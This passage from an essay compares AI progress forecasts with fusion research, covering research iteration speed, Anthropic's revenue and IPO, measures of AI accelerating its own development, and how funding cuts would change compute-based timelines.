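Davidson cares about the fixed-compute figure because it bears on whether AI could keep improving itself without new chips, which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about. In many models of that process, the outcome depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress speeds up by itself if *r* is above 1, because improvements outpace the rising difficulty of finding more, and slows down if *r* is below 1. If part of the measured efficiency gain came from bigger runs, *r* is lower than it looks. Davidson guesses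 that the correction is small, since companies probably compare models only months apart, and he asks them to publish the fixed-compute numbers so that others can check.

Equal-method runs would be most informative on the abilities that sceptics say are missing, such as designing a useful experiment or learning a new job from a few days' practice. If a score stayed flat while compute grew a hundredfold, that would be strong evidence of a hidden requirement. Goldston's comparison of tokamaks implied that the triple product would stay flat in this way as heating increased. But the choice of measure matters, because the heat stored in the plasma still rose with the heating, so anyone tracking only that would have seen steady progress.

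A single score of zero, like the one METR's staff gave to the AI-designed evaluations, doesn't show whether scores would stay at zero or rise with more compute. To find out, METR would need graded scores for several generations of models, and preferably for models that differ only in size.

A slow rise would be the hardest result to interpret. Suppose a judgement score improves by 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A company that needs 30 more points would then need a million times as much compute. In recent years the compute used in the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, and at that pace the increase would take about 11 years. If algorithmic progress also tripled effective compute each year, it would take just under six. Compute would then be making up for the missing ingredient, as Kokotajlo argued, but somebody with the right idea could get the same improvement without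 such a large increase.

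## Does partial success pay, and how quickly can builders try again?

Finding a missing ingredient takes repeated trials and the money to pay for them, and fusion researchers have been short of both. They can wait decades for a new machine, and one that falls short has no electricity to sell, so missed dates helped to shrink budgets and lengthen the next wait. AI companies release a new model every few months and sell it long before it can do everything a person can. Optimists think this frees AI from fusion's cycle of missed promises and budget cuts. Sceptics answer that the AI industry spends far more than it earns, and can do so because investors believe its promises.

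### Ten years a machine, six months a model

| Machine | Work began | First run | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | Mid-1970s | 1982 | About 7 |
| National Ignition Facility | 1995 (approval) | 2009 | 14 |
| SPARC | 2018 (company founded) | 2027 (planned) | 9 |
| ITER | 2006 (founding agreement) | 2034 (planned research) | 28 |

Ten years per machine is a fair round figure, though generous to tokamaks, because SPARC will start about 45 years after TFTR did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026, with gaps of six, five and seven months.

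Suppose a capability needs five corrections, and builders can find each one only by running a complete system. The corrections would take 50 years if each fusion machine takes ten years, but 2.5 years if each AI model takes six months. AI forecasters could therefore overlook as many problems as fusion forecasters did and still miss by only a few years.

The example overstates the time fusion needs, because many corrections don't need a new machine. Operators can fire a tokamak many times a day, and TFTR's team got around its confinement crisis within about a year. If four of the five corrections take a year each on an existing machine and only one needs a new machine, the total falls to 14 years. Laser fusion teams get fewer attempts on each machine. At 20 to 30 ignition attempts a year, the National Ignition Facility's team could have made only 200 to 300 in the decade between the failed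 campaign and breakeven.

The calculation is also too favorable to AI. Companies develop several models at once, so a lesson from one may come too late for the next. If each correction takes two generations, the total is five years. More importantly, quick trials help only when builders have an idea to test. If one of the five corrections needs an idea that takes ten years to arrive, AI's total is 12 years even with quick trials.

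Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that this last case is unusual. It says field-changing ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it" and try again. The National Ignition Facility reached breakeven in a similar way, through many small improvements. Anthropic concedes that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea.

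Between model generations, researchers can also run many small experiments cheaply. In one that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Fusion researchers also drew wrong conclusions about large machines from small ones, but an AI company can find out within months whether a result holds at full scale.

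### What an unfinished machine earns

A tokamak below breakeven produces no power to sell. Its builders can sell parts, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems does with its magnet tape, or find another customer, as Livermore did with the weapons programme. Otherwise they depend on funding from investors or governments that expect results from a later machine, which rewards builders for forecasting early dates.

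Private investors have recently been generous by fusion's standards. Commonwealth raised $1 billion in August 2026, the largest round for any fusion company since its own $1.8 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News. Helion has raised $1.5 billion since 2013, including $465 million in June, and its investors value it at $15.5 billion. It reached that valuation by promising commercial fusion years ahead of its competitors, according to *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026), but it softened the promise this year. Commonwealth has raised $4 billion in total, about 30 percent of all the capital that fusion companies have raised, which implies an industry total of roughly $13 billion.

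Anthropic took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The table combines figures from Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The margin is operating profit as a percentage of revenue, and it leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue (billions) | Growth on previous quarter | Adjusted operating margin |
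|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 | | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 | 147% | 19% |
| Third | $16.8 | 45% | 11% |

In the second quarter the company earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, up from about 70 cents at the end of 2025. It says 11,900 businesses now spend more than $100,000 a year with it, compared with 950 in September 2025. Most of its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year was a $72.4 billion accounting charge, taken because notes that convert into the company's shares had risen in value. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

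On November 19 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. That is six times what fusion companies have ever raised. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. This was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors were plainly paying for a forecast as well as a business. In the prospectus, Anthropic looks forward to an "age of miracles", and Mowshowitz reads its core plan as using AI to develop better AI, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals.

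AI companies also make promises, but missing them does less harm. If Anthropic's next model disappoints, its customers can keep paying for the current one. A collapse is still possible, however. The AI boom of the early 1980s also had paying customers, and it ended when the programs proved too narrow.

### How far AI speeds up its own development

An unfinished AI model can also help build the next one. Anthropic has published several measurements of this, which vary considerably in quality.

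The most quoted figure is the share of code written by Claude. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's systems before February 2025, more than 80 percent by May 2026 and more than 90 percent in September. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites the amended prospectus. Anthropic said that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. A fivefold jump in one quarter makes the measure even harder to interpret.

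*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and people supervise. Claude did none of the tasks fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of them.

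Claude graded Claude's work, so the absolute figures may be off, but a consistent bias would have less effect on the rise since February. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

Tests with a fixed goal are more convincing. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing its checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the company chose the goal and a clock measures the result, so this is the kind of checkable work Narayanan expects AI to do well.

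In one test of judgement, Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the person's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. Because the researchers deliberately picked people's mistakes, the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than people do, but it does suggest that the models' judgement is improving.

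### Faster staff and faster progress

Faster staff do not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments still wait for chips. In March 2026, the median guess among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it saw.

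Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that conversion. It guesses that progress would double if staff worked five times as fast, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eight times. Greenblatt's formula implies about 3.5 times if the supply of chips stays fixed. If overall progress rises as some power of staff speed, each estimate implies a different increase in progress from the same fourfold gain in staff speed.

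| Estimate | Staff speed-up that doubles progress | Progress when staff work four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 2.1 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 | 1.3 times |

METR's October estimate of a doubling is at the top of this range, though staff may have sped up further since March. The code figures also leave the pace of progress uncertain, since people who agree on how much staff have sped up can disagree about whether progress is a third faster or twice as fast.

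Other companies' measurements are less complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks its researchers' code, experiments and use of agents, and describes the agents' performance as uneven. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Claude was still writing almost none of Anthropic's code when the acceleration began, so AI's help with programming can't have caused it. Epoch points instead to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

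Models still fall short outside the companies' own tests. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

### Spending ahead of revenue

AI earns much more than fusion does, but much less than the industry spends. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of the economy. That is more than twelve times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, though the data centres also serve other AI companies and other uses. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, as summarised in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That would be a larger share of the economy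 than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms.

Much of the risk lies with a few firms. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend about twice that in 2026. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that builders increasingly rely on forms of debt that hide the risk.

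Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, by Tully's count. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of the smaller sum. That $441 billion is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company needs rapid growth to pay for this, but its growth slowed sharply over the summer. Mowshowitz blames models that customers disliked and strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. OpenAI may be slowing too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). Anthropic also depends on five customers for about a quarter of its revenue.

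Investors have already shown that they can lose confidence. On July 23 the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced strong sales that day but had spent more cash than it took in. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the sale, but they were about 45 percent above it by December 4.

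Customers' own gains are the other weak point. Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the building boom has added to American output. By the third quarter, spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of output. But builders imported about three-quarters of what they bought, and imports don't count towards a country's output, so the boom has added about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6 percent.

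These figures measure only spending, because Furman left out any gain in productivity. He thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he told Yicai that he expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, far below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He roughly estimates that most firms have not yet seriously adopted AI, some are losing time while they learn, and perhaps a tenth have worked out how to benefit from it.

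Economists at the Federal Reserve agree that the effect is small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent rise in productivity to causes that probably predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. Their finding fits Narayanan's view that businesses adopt technology much more slowly than laboratories improve it. It doesn't show whether today's buyers are paying for results or for experiments, and they may stop paying for experiments.

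### What a fall in funding would do to compute forecasts

Forecasts based on compute usually assume that companies will keep buying it at the recent pace. Spending has to rise quickly to keep up that pace, because chips improve much more slowly than training runs grow. Suppose a forecaster expects some ability to arrive after a thousandfold rise in effective compute, and chips give 40 percent more compute per dollar each year. The largest training runs have lately grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better methods have tripled what a given amount of compute can do.

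| Scenario | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from methods | Combined | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 3.6 | 3 | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Spending stays flat and chips get no cheaper | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Spending halves, then stays flat | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.7 |

Only the last row includes the effect of compute on research. By Greenblatt's formula, halving the compute for experiments slows progress in methods by about 27 percent, so a threefold yearly gain becomes about 2.2-fold. The row with flat spending leaves this effect out, so it is probably too optimistic unless AI's own labour makes up the difference.

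Shortages would have much the same effect as a cut, because each dollar would buy less compute. Data-centre demand has already raised the price of memory chips, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), a publication of the New York Federal Reserve, finds the increase spreading to consumer electronics. Anthropic lists chip factories, the electricity grid and the connections between chips as possible limits on AI progress. These limits could also slow the rate at which companies try new models. A company can produce a new model every six months while the next one fits into an existing data centre, but if it has to wait for a new power station, its trials become slower, more like those of tokamak builders. There is no sign of this yet in the gaps between Anthropic's models, which are five to seven months.

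A fall in AI funding would still do less damage than Congress's cuts did to fusion in the 1990s. When the government closed TFTR, its researchers lost the machine. Trained AI models would keep working, and the data centres would remain even if their owners went bankrupt. Furman's simulation suggests that the wider economy could absorb the shock, with growth about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

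The timing of a crash matters most. Companies have already built or ordered much of the capacity that forecasts for 2027 and 2028 rely on, and Anthropic must pay for most of its share whether it uses it or not. Forecasts for the 2030s depend on spending that nobody has committed yet. A crash next year would therefore affect Kokotajlo's dates less than Erdil's median of 2040, although Erdil already expects slower progress.
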